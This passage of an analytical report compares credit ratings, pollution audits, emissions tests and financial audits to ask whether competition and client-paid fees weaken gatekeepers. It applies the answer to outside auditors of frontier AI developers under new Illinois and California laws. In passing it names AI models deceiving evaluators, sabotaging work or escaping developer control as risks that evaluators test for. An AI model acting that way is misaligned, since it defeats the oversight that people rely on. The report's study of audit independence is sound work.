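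The CDO evidence shows that two large agencies with valuable reputations were enough to produce catering. It cannot establish how much damage an extra agency would have done, because it does not compare periods of weak and strong competition.

After the crisis, regulators encouraged new agencies to enter the market. By 2020, two of them, KBRA and DBRS, had shares of 52% and 32% of the American market for rating mortgage securities. (All agencies' shares add up to more than 100% because one security can have several ratings.) *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market*, a European Central Bank working paper by van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink (2022), compared the grades that different agencies gave to the same tranches from 2017 to 2020.

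When Moody's gained market share, KBRA became more generous relative to Moody's, but DBRS became stricter. When DBRS gained market share, DBRS gave the higher grades. KBRA was also more lenient towards large issuers, which have more future business to offer. These comparisons show that the agencies responded to competition as well as to credit risk, but they don't show which agency's grades were right.

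Earlier studies that van Breemen and colleagues review also have mixed results. Flynn and Ghent found that small agencies entering the market for commercial-mortgage securities gave higher ratings than the large agencies, often by several steps. Morkoetter and colleagues found no evidence that agencies biased their ratings to gain market share. In the market for government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that DBRS used a relatively lenient policy to gain market share, but that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

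### When a rival had to be better

Raymond McDaniel, then a senior executive at Moody's, told American regulators in 2002 that new agencies had historically attracted issuers by offering higher ratings. His company had an interest in discouraging new competitors, and S&P's move into rating insurance companies is a counterexample to his claim.

An insurer's rating measures its ability to pay claims. For decades, A.M. Best was the only significant agency rating insurers, until S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, used public data on American property and liability insurers to estimate each one's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that an insurer had to be safer to get a grade from S&P than to get the equivalent grade from A.M. Best.

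Insurers paid for these ratings, just as issuers pay for bond ratings, yet some paid S&P for a stricter one. Doherty and colleagues attribute this to A.M. Best's broad grades. Each grade covered insurers of varying quality, so the best in a grade looked no safer to customers than the worst. The best insurers could gain by paying S&P to set them apart, whereas a second lenient rating would have given customers no new information. Consistent with this explanation, the insurers that sought a second rating were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. A.M. Best also responded to the competition by disclosing more information.

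Corporate customers cared about the difference. Brokers often would not recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rated below A−, and lower-rated insurers had to charge less for their policies. S&P also already had a reputation from rating bonds. An unknown agency might have found it harder to sell strict ratings, because customers would have had no reason to trust them.

Issuers gained another reason to want a favourable Fitch rating when a leading bond index changed its rules in July 2005. The index had classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P grades, so a bond that only one of them rated investment grade counted as junk. It then began to include Fitch and use the middle of the three grades, which meant a favourable Fitch rating could lift such a bond into investment grade. A rule about whose opinions count can therefore make a lenient opinion useful to an issuer even if no investor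 finds it informative. This change came too late to explain most of Becker and Milbourn's results.

According to Becker and Milbourn's 2009 draft, competition also helped in Hong and Kacperczyk's study of stock analysts, which used a merger as a natural experiment. A merger can reduce the number of analysts who follow a company for reasons unrelated to that company, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of competition. Analysts have personal reputations, which they can take to another employer.

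| Market | Who pays the judge | When errors show | What a rival could offer the client | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | The issuer | Often years later | A third grade that might settle a disagreement | Ratings probably less informative; effect on their level disputed |
| CDOs before 2008 | The bank selling the deal | When loans began to fail | A larger AAA tranche | Each agency moved towards the laxer one |
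| Insurers' strength | The insurer | When an insurer fails, which is rare | A stricter grade that sets it apart | More information |
| Company earnings | Investors, indirectly | Usually within a year | Nothing; investors are the customers | Less bias |

Who pays clearly matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because insurers paid S&P and still got stricter ratings. The speed of feedback cannot explain that case either, since insurers rarely fail. The most important factor seems to have been that insurers already had a rating, so S&P's was valuable only if it was more demanding. For stock analysts, payment by investors and quick feedback both encouraged accuracy, so we cannot tell from the evidence which mattered more. Payment may make a difference even within the corporate bond market, where a study by Xia, cited by Griffin and colleagues, found that S&P's ratings improved when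 it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors.

A second AI auditor might therefore raise standards if developers with good safety practices wanted to stand out and their customers could tell when a report was stricter.

### Private ratings for insurers

The dispute has recently moved to private credit, mostly loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly to companies. American life insurers have bought a lot of this debt. Much of it carries a private letter rating, which the agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

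Regulators require the insurers that buy the debt to hold less capital against better-rated investments, so a generous rating can save money for both the borrower and the insurer. Insurers may therefore prefer a lax agency, even though investors are supposed to discipline one by ignoring its ratings. If the rating is wrong, some of the risk falls on policyholders, who chose neither the investment nor the agency.

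Private ratings have spread quickly. According to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), their share of the filings reviewed by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state insurance regulators coordinate, rose from 25% in 2023 to 42% in 2024. Small and medium-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS (formerly DBRS), issued more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers used.

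The NAIC has its own analysts, who grade some of the securities that insurers hold. In 2023, 109 securities switched from one of these official grades to a private letter rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that about 97% of them received a better grade and that the average improvement was 2.74 steps. Smaller agencies rated the securities an average of 3.01 steps above the official grade, and larger ones 1.9 steps above it, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. In 17 cases, the difference moved a security from speculative grade to investment grade.

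These numbers probably overstate the gap for all private ratings. An issuer has most reason to leave the official analysts when they have been unusually harsh, so the securities that switch are not a random sample. KBRA points out that the study covered only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held, and that the NAIC later withdrew it. The study also compared one opinion with another, so it could not show whether the private agencies were too generous or the official analysts too strict. Still, even the larger agencies' ratings were almost two steps higher, which suggests that the problem, if there is one, is not limited to small firms.

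Researchers at Columbia University have since compared privately and publicly rated bonds whose ratings led to the same regulatory grade. The privately rated bonds later suffered more write-downs but fewer downgrades, and the researchers concluded that private ratings systematically understate risk, as The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported. This is stronger evidence than the NAIC comparison because the researchers checked the ratings against what happened to the bonds. But their study does not separate the effect of competition from the effect of secrecy.

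KBRA disputes the study's estimate of how much extra capital insurers would need. According to Private Equity Wire, the researchers assumed that every private rating was two steps too high, although their strongest evidence came from speculative-grade debt, a small part of the market. S&P Global (2026), whose ratings agency competes with KBRA, found that about 95% of the privately rated bonds life insurers bought in one recent quarter had investment-grade designations. KBRA's objection therefore weakens the estimate for the whole market but does not explain the losses on the riskier bonds.

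In August 2024 the NAIC voted to let its analysts challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*, in Insurance Business, says the analysts could override a rating that differs from their own by more than three steps. The average gap in the 2023 comparison would be too small to trigger an override. Insurance Business gives January 2026 as the start date for the new power, but KBRA (2026) said in June that the start had been delayed. By September the NAIC was planning further checks on ratings as part of tighter rules for insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*.

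### The smaller agencies' case

Nearly everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. Fitch, once the newcomer, has accused smaller agencies of inflating private ratings and would gain if insurers stopped using those agencies. The smaller agencies want more competition in public corporate bonds, where the old leaders still dominate. In *Finishing What Congress Started*, Sibthorpe, an executive at Morningstar DBRS, calculates that at the end of 2024 S&P rated 94% of a large sample of American investment-grade corporate bonds and Moody's rated 99%.

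Sibthorpe blames rules that have little to do with accuracy. Some bond indexes count only ratings from the three largest agencies, and the guidelines of many pension funds and other investors have similar restrictions. An issuer gains little from hiring a better small agency if major investors cannot use its rating. He argues that agencies are under less pressure to innovate or get their ratings right when their clients have no realistic alternative. Relying on so few firms, he says, also exposes the whole market to their mistakes.

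He also cites structured finance as proof that competition and quality can coexist. The European Central Bank paper gives that claim little support, since it found that agencies adjusted their ratings in response to their rivals' market shares.

Sibthorpe's most useful proposal is for American regulators to publish a table comparing how each agency's grades have performed over time, as he says Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union already do. Investors could then see whether a newcomer's A was as safe as an incumbent's, and a strict agency could use the table to show them that it was strict. The table would be least informative about the safest grades, because so few borrowers with those grades default. In Becker and Milbourn's data, which covered more than a decade of American companies, no firm rated AA− or higher defaulted within three years.

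## What competition did to audits and inspections

A credit rating may take years to prove wrong, but someone else can check a pollution reading within days by sampling the same pipe or chimney again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010 that included such checks and also changed who chose and paid the auditors. The researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both the usual client-pays arrangement and an alternative.

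### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that might pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times, sampled the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The rules included safeguards against cosy relationships. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Teams had to renew their certificates every two years. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports risked losing its certificate, and its reports for other plants could become void too.

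Prices suggest that these safeguards did little. An honest audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants said they paid about 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking and analysing all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, partly on the grounds that the regulator never followed them up. An auditor who approved a dirty plant therefore had little reason to expect trouble, so q in the refusal condition was close to zero.

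The experiment covered all 473 plants that appeared to need a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
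| Who checked the auditor's readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but not which plants the colleges would visit. Back-checks typically took place ten days after the audit. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for work, because they were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plant. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

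Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limits. The back-checks found that only 56% were, so auditors had falsely passed about 29% of readings. For particulates (soot and dust from boilers), auditors reported only 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty.

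Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limits when they worked under the new terms. Comparing each firm's errors, measured against the back-checks, also suggested more honest reporting under the new terms, but there were too few back-checks to rule out chance.

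Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants just over a limit. The estimated fall depends partly on a few extreme readings. Capping the highest 1% reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

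An honest audit therefore helped only where someone was prepared to act on it. In a separate part of the project, government teams roughly doubled inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers' report to their funder, found that inspectors issued more citations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers explained that an inspection was still several steps away from a serious penalty.

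### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They also doubt that some of the parts would have worked alone. Without checks, auditors could have taken a higher fee and kept inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have helped auditors win clients, giving them a reason to be lenient despite the back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor still needs a fee that covers the cost of the work.

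There is some evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and back-checks. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump under the old system. Back-checks may also have had an effect. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system too, apparently because they realized that someone might check their work there. Neither comparison used random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main results.

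There is no separate evidence on the effect of random assignment, which stopped auditors from competing for clients. In Gujarat, auditors lied under one set of incentives and mostly stopped under another, but the two sets differed in more than competition for clients. The experiment also did not vary the number of rival auditors. Dozens of audit firms were active throughout, and more of them wanted work under the new system than it could employ. Honest reporting seems possible in a market with many auditors, provided they do not have to please the plants to get work.

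The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors might eventually have started colluding with the people who checked them. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

### How honest auditors stayed in business

A few auditors were accurate even under the old system. The same four researchers tried to explain how these auditors survived in *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013). They could measure the accuracy of 17 of the 45 audit firms at plants that had chosen their own auditor. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, although for eight of them the difference could have been due to chance. The worst firm under-reported by one and a half standard deviations.

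Accurate auditors seem to have charged more, even though one would expect plants to avoid them. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, but with only 17 firms, this difference could easily be chance. The evidence is clearer that plants with accurate auditors received about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders or disconnected utilities.

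Duflo and colleagues think cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to reassure the regulator, whose head said the Board could tell good auditors from bad ones. S&P's strict ratings were useful to the best insurers for much the same reason. But the link between accurate auditors and fewer penalties was just as strong after the researchers controlled for each plant's past pollution, so an auditor's reputation may have protected some plants that did not deserve it.

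Either way, reputation supported only a small market for accurate audits. It gave clean plants a reason to pay for accuracy, because the regulator could recognize it, but dirty plants were still better off with lenient auditors.

### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, private garages, petrol stations and car dealers test vehicle emissions, and the number of rivals they face varies. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted the competitors within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each station and found an average of 1.6.

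The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. The fee was small compared with the repair work a loyal customer might bring. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year. A failed test could bring in some repair work immediately, but the owner could take the car elsewhere. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and stations with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose these customers.

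Bennett and colleagues found that stations with more rivals passed a larger share of cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for neighbourhood and year. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival turned slightly more than one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates continued to rise until a station had five or six rivals.

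Several comparisons suggest that the extra passes came from leniency towards customers:

- City governments, universities and utilities ran 442 stations that tested only their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby.
- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, and competition had no clear effect on whether their cars passed.
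- The effect appeared in cars from model year 2000 or earlier but almost vanished in newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, and the testing rules made this trick much easier with the older cars.

The difference between older and newer cars suggests that competition does the most damage where the examiner has room to skew the result. An auditor judging whether an AI developer's safety controls are adequate has far more discretion than a mechanic reading codes from a car.

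New stations reacted to competition more strongly than established ones. They also had more reason to be desperate for customers, since 40% of them closed within a year. With no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was about one percentage point lower than an established station's. With each additional rival, the new station's rate rose by 0.22 points more than the established station's, so on these estimates new stations were more lenient only when they had at least five rivals nearby.

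Bennett and colleagues caution that they have not proved causation, because stations choose where to open. The effect they estimate for nearby competition is also small, at about 39,000 extra passes in four years, or roughly 2% of the number of cars that failed. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. If fraud was anywhere near that common in the newer tests, the number of rivals within two blocks accounts for only a little of it. A station with no close neighbours still had a reason to please its customers, who could drive further. The harm from the extra passes may be disproportionately large, though, because the worst 1% of cars produce about a fifth of all vehicle emissions.

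New York and the Gujarat experiment both fixed the examiner's fee. In New York, drivers still chose the station, so leniency became one of the main ways stations could compete. Clients can still shop for a favourable verdict when fees are fixed, though a fixed fee may stop auditors from cutting corners to offer a lower price.

### Enron's auditor

Financial audits are harder to study because nobody can repeat them with a quick test. They also include the best-known case of a gatekeeper failing a client's investors. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, shortly after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of only five large accounting firms, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing.

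That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so according to the reputational theory, the firm should have been willing to lose the client. After prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents, its clients left and it collapsed in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

One likely explanation is that the firm and the people running the audit had different stakes. The Houston partners decided whether to object, and they would have suffered badly from losing Enron's business (F in the refusal condition), whereas the whole firm shared the value of Andersen's reputation (V). A large accounting firm that audits AI developers could have the same problem if one office or partner depended on a single developer.

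Enron is weak evidence about how competition affects audits. A single failure cannot show whether more or fewer rivals would have made Andersen stricter, and the consulting fees gave Andersen another reason to keep the client happy.

### Does competition make financial audits worse?

Researchers often judge audit quality by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement usually means the auditor approved incorrect figures. This measure misses errors that nobody discovers.

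Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, compared American metropolitan areas and found that companies were more likely to restate their accounts where auditors faced more local competition. Policymakers had feared the opposite, that too little competition was making audits worse. *Audit Market Competition and Audit Quality* reports a similar pattern, even after allowing for the possibility that audit quality also affects competition.

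Shopping for opinions might explain these results. In *Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition* (2016), Newton, Persellin and colleagues studied auditors' opinions on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. They found that companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions mainly in competitive markets. Among companies that dismissed their auditor, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the reporting period, perhaps because by then the company had a good idea of the auditor's opinion. Audits of internal controls are probably more like AI safety audits than audits of accounts are, because the auditor judges a company's safeguards instead of its figures.

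Other researchers have found the reverse. Boone and colleagues found that auditors in more concentrated markets were more tolerant of clients who manipulated their earnings. Francis and colleagues found that clients of the four largest firms had lower-quality earnings in countries where one or two of those firms dominated the others.

Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure competition. Most use concentration, which is high when a few firms do most of the audits in a city. But an auditor with a large local share may still face rivals from elsewhere, and one with a small share may have loyal clients that no other firm is pursuing. Hallman, Kartapanis and Schmidt (2019), in *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market*, therefore looked for signs that rivals were bidding for particular clients.

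Before bidding for a company's audit, an accounting firm usually reads the company's financial filings on a public database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission publishes partly masked internet addresses of the people who view each file, and the four largest accounting firms own big blocks of addresses. Hallman and colleagues could therefore see when one of the four was reading the filings of another's client. Such views tripled in the three months before a company announced a change of auditor, which suggests they were a reasonable sign of bidding.

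When rivals appeared to be bidding but the existing auditor kept the client, the company was less likely to restate its accounts afterwards, and its audit fees rose more slowly. Hallman and colleagues concluded that competition had made the existing auditor more careful rather than more compliant. Bidding was rarer in industries where one or two auditors had most of the clients, but they found no sign that it was rarer in cities where the audit market was concentrated. This casts doubt on city concentration as a measure of competition, which many of the earlier results relied on.

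This is the most direct measure of competition in these studies, but it is not conclusive. Since 2002, American law has made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Committees that invite other firms to bid may also be more likely to insist on accurate accounts, and that insistence, rather than the bidding, could explain why there were fewer restatements. The study covers only the four largest firms competing for each other's clients, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a small, unknown auditor bids.

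The results would also fit with Gujarat if the committees want rigorous audits, because bidders would then have to compete on rigour. But Newton and colleagues' evidence of opinion shopping suggests that some companies still wanted a clean report even with these committees in place.

### Why having few large firms has not been enough

Even if competition for clients weakens auditors, a market with very few of them won't necessarily produce good audits, because some effects of concentration make auditors less careful. Mergers and Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large accounting firms from eight in the 1980s to four by 2002. Hallman and colleagues cite figures from 2008 showing that these four audited companies worth 98% of the American stock market.

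A client can credibly threaten to leave if it has even one willing alternative. Enron could have turned to four other large firms, and in credit ratings, two big agencies were enough for competition to make them cater to clients. Concentration reduces this pressure much more when clients have almost no alternatives. This happens in auditing because the law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company to which it sells certain other services, and some companies insist on an auditor that specializes in their industry. Such an auditor can more safely refuse a client's demands, but it can also do mediocre work without losing the client.

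Having so few firms also makes it costly to punish one. *Competition in the Audit Market* estimates that American companies would lose the equivalent of $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year if one of the four disappeared, before counting any rise in fees. A regulator might hesitate to impose a penalty that could destroy such a firm, which would be much harder to replace than a small auditor in Gujarat. If the firm expects this hesitation, the threat of closure deters misconduct less.

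Duflo and colleagues still expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, but they think recent American history shows that concentration does not reliably keep reporting honest without oversight. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, argue that audits of public companies are better than people generally believe if judged only by whether the auditor's opinion was accurate. They note that regulators have called this test simplistic. A high accuracy rate can reflect honest clients as well as careful auditors. If 95 companies in 100 had sound accounts, an auditor who approved all 100 without looking would be right 95% of the time. Careless approval was far more likely to be wrong in Gujarat, where more than 40% of readings broke the limits.

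Even if American audits are now very good, it would be hard to attribute that to market concentration. The number of large audit firms fell to four in 2002, the same year Congress created a board to oversee auditors, restricted their consulting work and took the choice of auditor away from management.

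## Judging AI auditors, who are chosen and paid by developers

There are very few auditors of AI developers, and they do not yet work under rules like those Congress imposed on financial auditors in 2002. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that no leading developer yet undergoes a true audit, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information would check its safety and security claims. Developers rely instead on a looser practice, in which outside specialists test a model, usually shortly before its release.

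### Who evaluates developers, and what they see

Most private evaluators are small non-profits that specialise in one kind of risk. Apollo Research looks for deception by AI models, and SecureBio assesses biological dangers. At the start of 2026, Apollo had 15 to 20 staff and METR, another leading evaluator, had between 21 and 50. The British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialist workforce is a few hundred people.

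Most evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers, as a customer could. They often have only days to do this, and seldom more than a few weeks. They almost never see the training data or the model's inner workings. The developer usually negotiates a confidential contract with the evaluator, which gives the developer influence over what the evaluator tests, when, and how much it publishes. Philanthropists and developers provide most of the evaluators' funding.

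Some arrangements go further. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage work, and some of the evidence behind it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through its training and question staff directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

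Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Closer access should give Accenture's evaluators better evidence, but they will be judging a company that is both a client and an important supplier of Accenture.

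Later that month, several of the largest AI companies joined a White House accord that calls on developers to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does leave these questions open. Even if every auditor's verdict is correct, a developer could shop for an auditor who accepts a narrow scope, and customers could mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

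### Why scarce auditors are still weak

A shortage of auditors may not give them the upper hand while audits remain voluntary, because a developer that receives an unwelcome finding can go without an audit, or test its own models and publish the results. If only a few organisations can do the work, the developer does have few other auditors to turn to, and that alone would make s in the refusal condition low.

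Auditors have very few possible clients, and Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one of them. Elsewhere, the limit is usually 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If a firm audited only frontier developers and each paid the same fee, it would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and ten to bring each down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues give seven examples of companies with safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A specialist auditor would need all seven as clients to meet the 15% limit, which would leave none for a competitor.

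If two specialists divided those seven developers between them, one would have three clients or fewer and would lose at least a third of its income if it upset one. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditors may need a higher ceiling, or other kinds of work. Large accounting and consulting firms already have other work, though the team serving a particular client may still depend on that client, as Arthur Andersen's Houston partners depended on Enron.

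Developers also have power over evaluators because they decide who gets early access to new models, which evaluators need to do useful research and stay relevant. In the refusal condition, F therefore includes the value of future access as well as fees. Even an evaluator that charges nothing could lose access by publishing a harsh report.

Developers are also likely employers for anyone who understands advanced AI well enough to audit it. An individual evaluator might hope for a job at the developer, even if their organisation does not care about keeping the client. None of this proves that evaluators have softened their findings, but it means that a shortage of auditors does not guarantee their independence.

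Compulsory audits should improve the auditors' position, because developers could no longer simply go without.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. Its governor signed Senate Bill (SB) 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

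Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on managing catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it counts as large if its annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Catastrophic risks are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, where the model has, for example, helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

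The developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft and what level of capability it considers dangerous. The developer sets that level itself, so a strict auditor could confirm that a company had followed a lenient framework. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" and on the quality of its internal controls. It does not have to judge whether a model is safe to release, and the audit rules do not make release conditional on a favourable report.

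The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make the fee depend on the audit's result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large commercial relationship like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count. However, the Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may include stricter rules on independence.

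Banning fees that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive, but auditors can still hope to be hired again, which Brundage and colleagues also regard as a problem. The Act does not limit how many years in a row a developer can keep the same auditor, and it does not require a developer to explain why it dismissed one.

The rules on publication are stronger. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state, so it cannot withhold a bad report and commission another. But, like a bond issuer, it could sound out several auditors before hiring one, and dismiss an auditor before the report is finished.

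Nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work. The report must describe the auditor's methods, name everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. These details would help an investigator if something went wrong. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on its premises. These limits can protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but they would also make the audit harder to check later.

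The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity might hurt more than the fine, but if it didn't, a developer that disliked every available auditor could afford to skip an audit.

It is also unclear whether enough auditors will be available. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Act requires a profession that does not exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* is more hopeful, since the delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the profession. New firms that have other clients might make developers less able to demand favours in return for access.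 But without an established reputation, new firms might be tempted to be lenient to win their first contracts.

Illinois officials can let a developer meet the audit requirement by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Congress could also override the state law altogether.

### Voluntary audits and registered auditors in California

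California is regulating AI auditors before requiring developers to hire them. Its governor signed two bills on September 9, 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs a state agency to draw up criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, and the state does not endorse the systems these organizations assess.

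A designated auditor may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the auditor manages conflicts of interest and remains free from the company's control. It must also create procedures for suspending or removing auditors that fail to follow appropriate standards, misrepresent facts in their reports or have conflicts that impair their independence. Each auditor must report annually on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding.

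The California law gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An audit is therefore useful even to a developer with no interest in the auditor's opinion. Credit ratings similarly became more valuable when regulators built them into their rules. But the California benefit is much weaker, because a court can still question the quality of the audit. A careless audit might even help the person suing, if it showed that the developer had overlooked an obvious danger.

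The other bill, Assembly Bill (AB) 1405, creates a public register. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A voluntary test of a model's abilities probably wouldn't count.

To register, auditors provide their contact details, any certifications, the standards they use and a description of their services. They do not have to pass an exam or prove that their past audits were accurate. They must keep their evidence for ten years and tell the client what they could not examine, which should make it harder to disguise a narrow audit as a broad one. However, the law only requires them to give the report to the client, not to make it public.

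Registered auditors may not audit their own work or take a job that would reasonably be expected to compromise their independence. The agency can investigate complaints and remove offenders from the register. It must keep reports of misconduct, but it does not have to publish them. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

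The legislature weakened one protection in AB 1405 before passing it. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after completing its audit. The final law prohibits individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit.

The legislature kept a narrower 12-month limit in the other direction. An earlier version barred an auditor from auditing any company that had employed it in the previous year. The final version applies only to individuals who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. This addresses the problem of people judging their own recent work, but does little about the temptation to please a future employer. With a longer ban, some people would refuse to audit if it ruled out a well-paid job for a year, and people with the right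 skills are already scarce.

### Who selects, pays and checks

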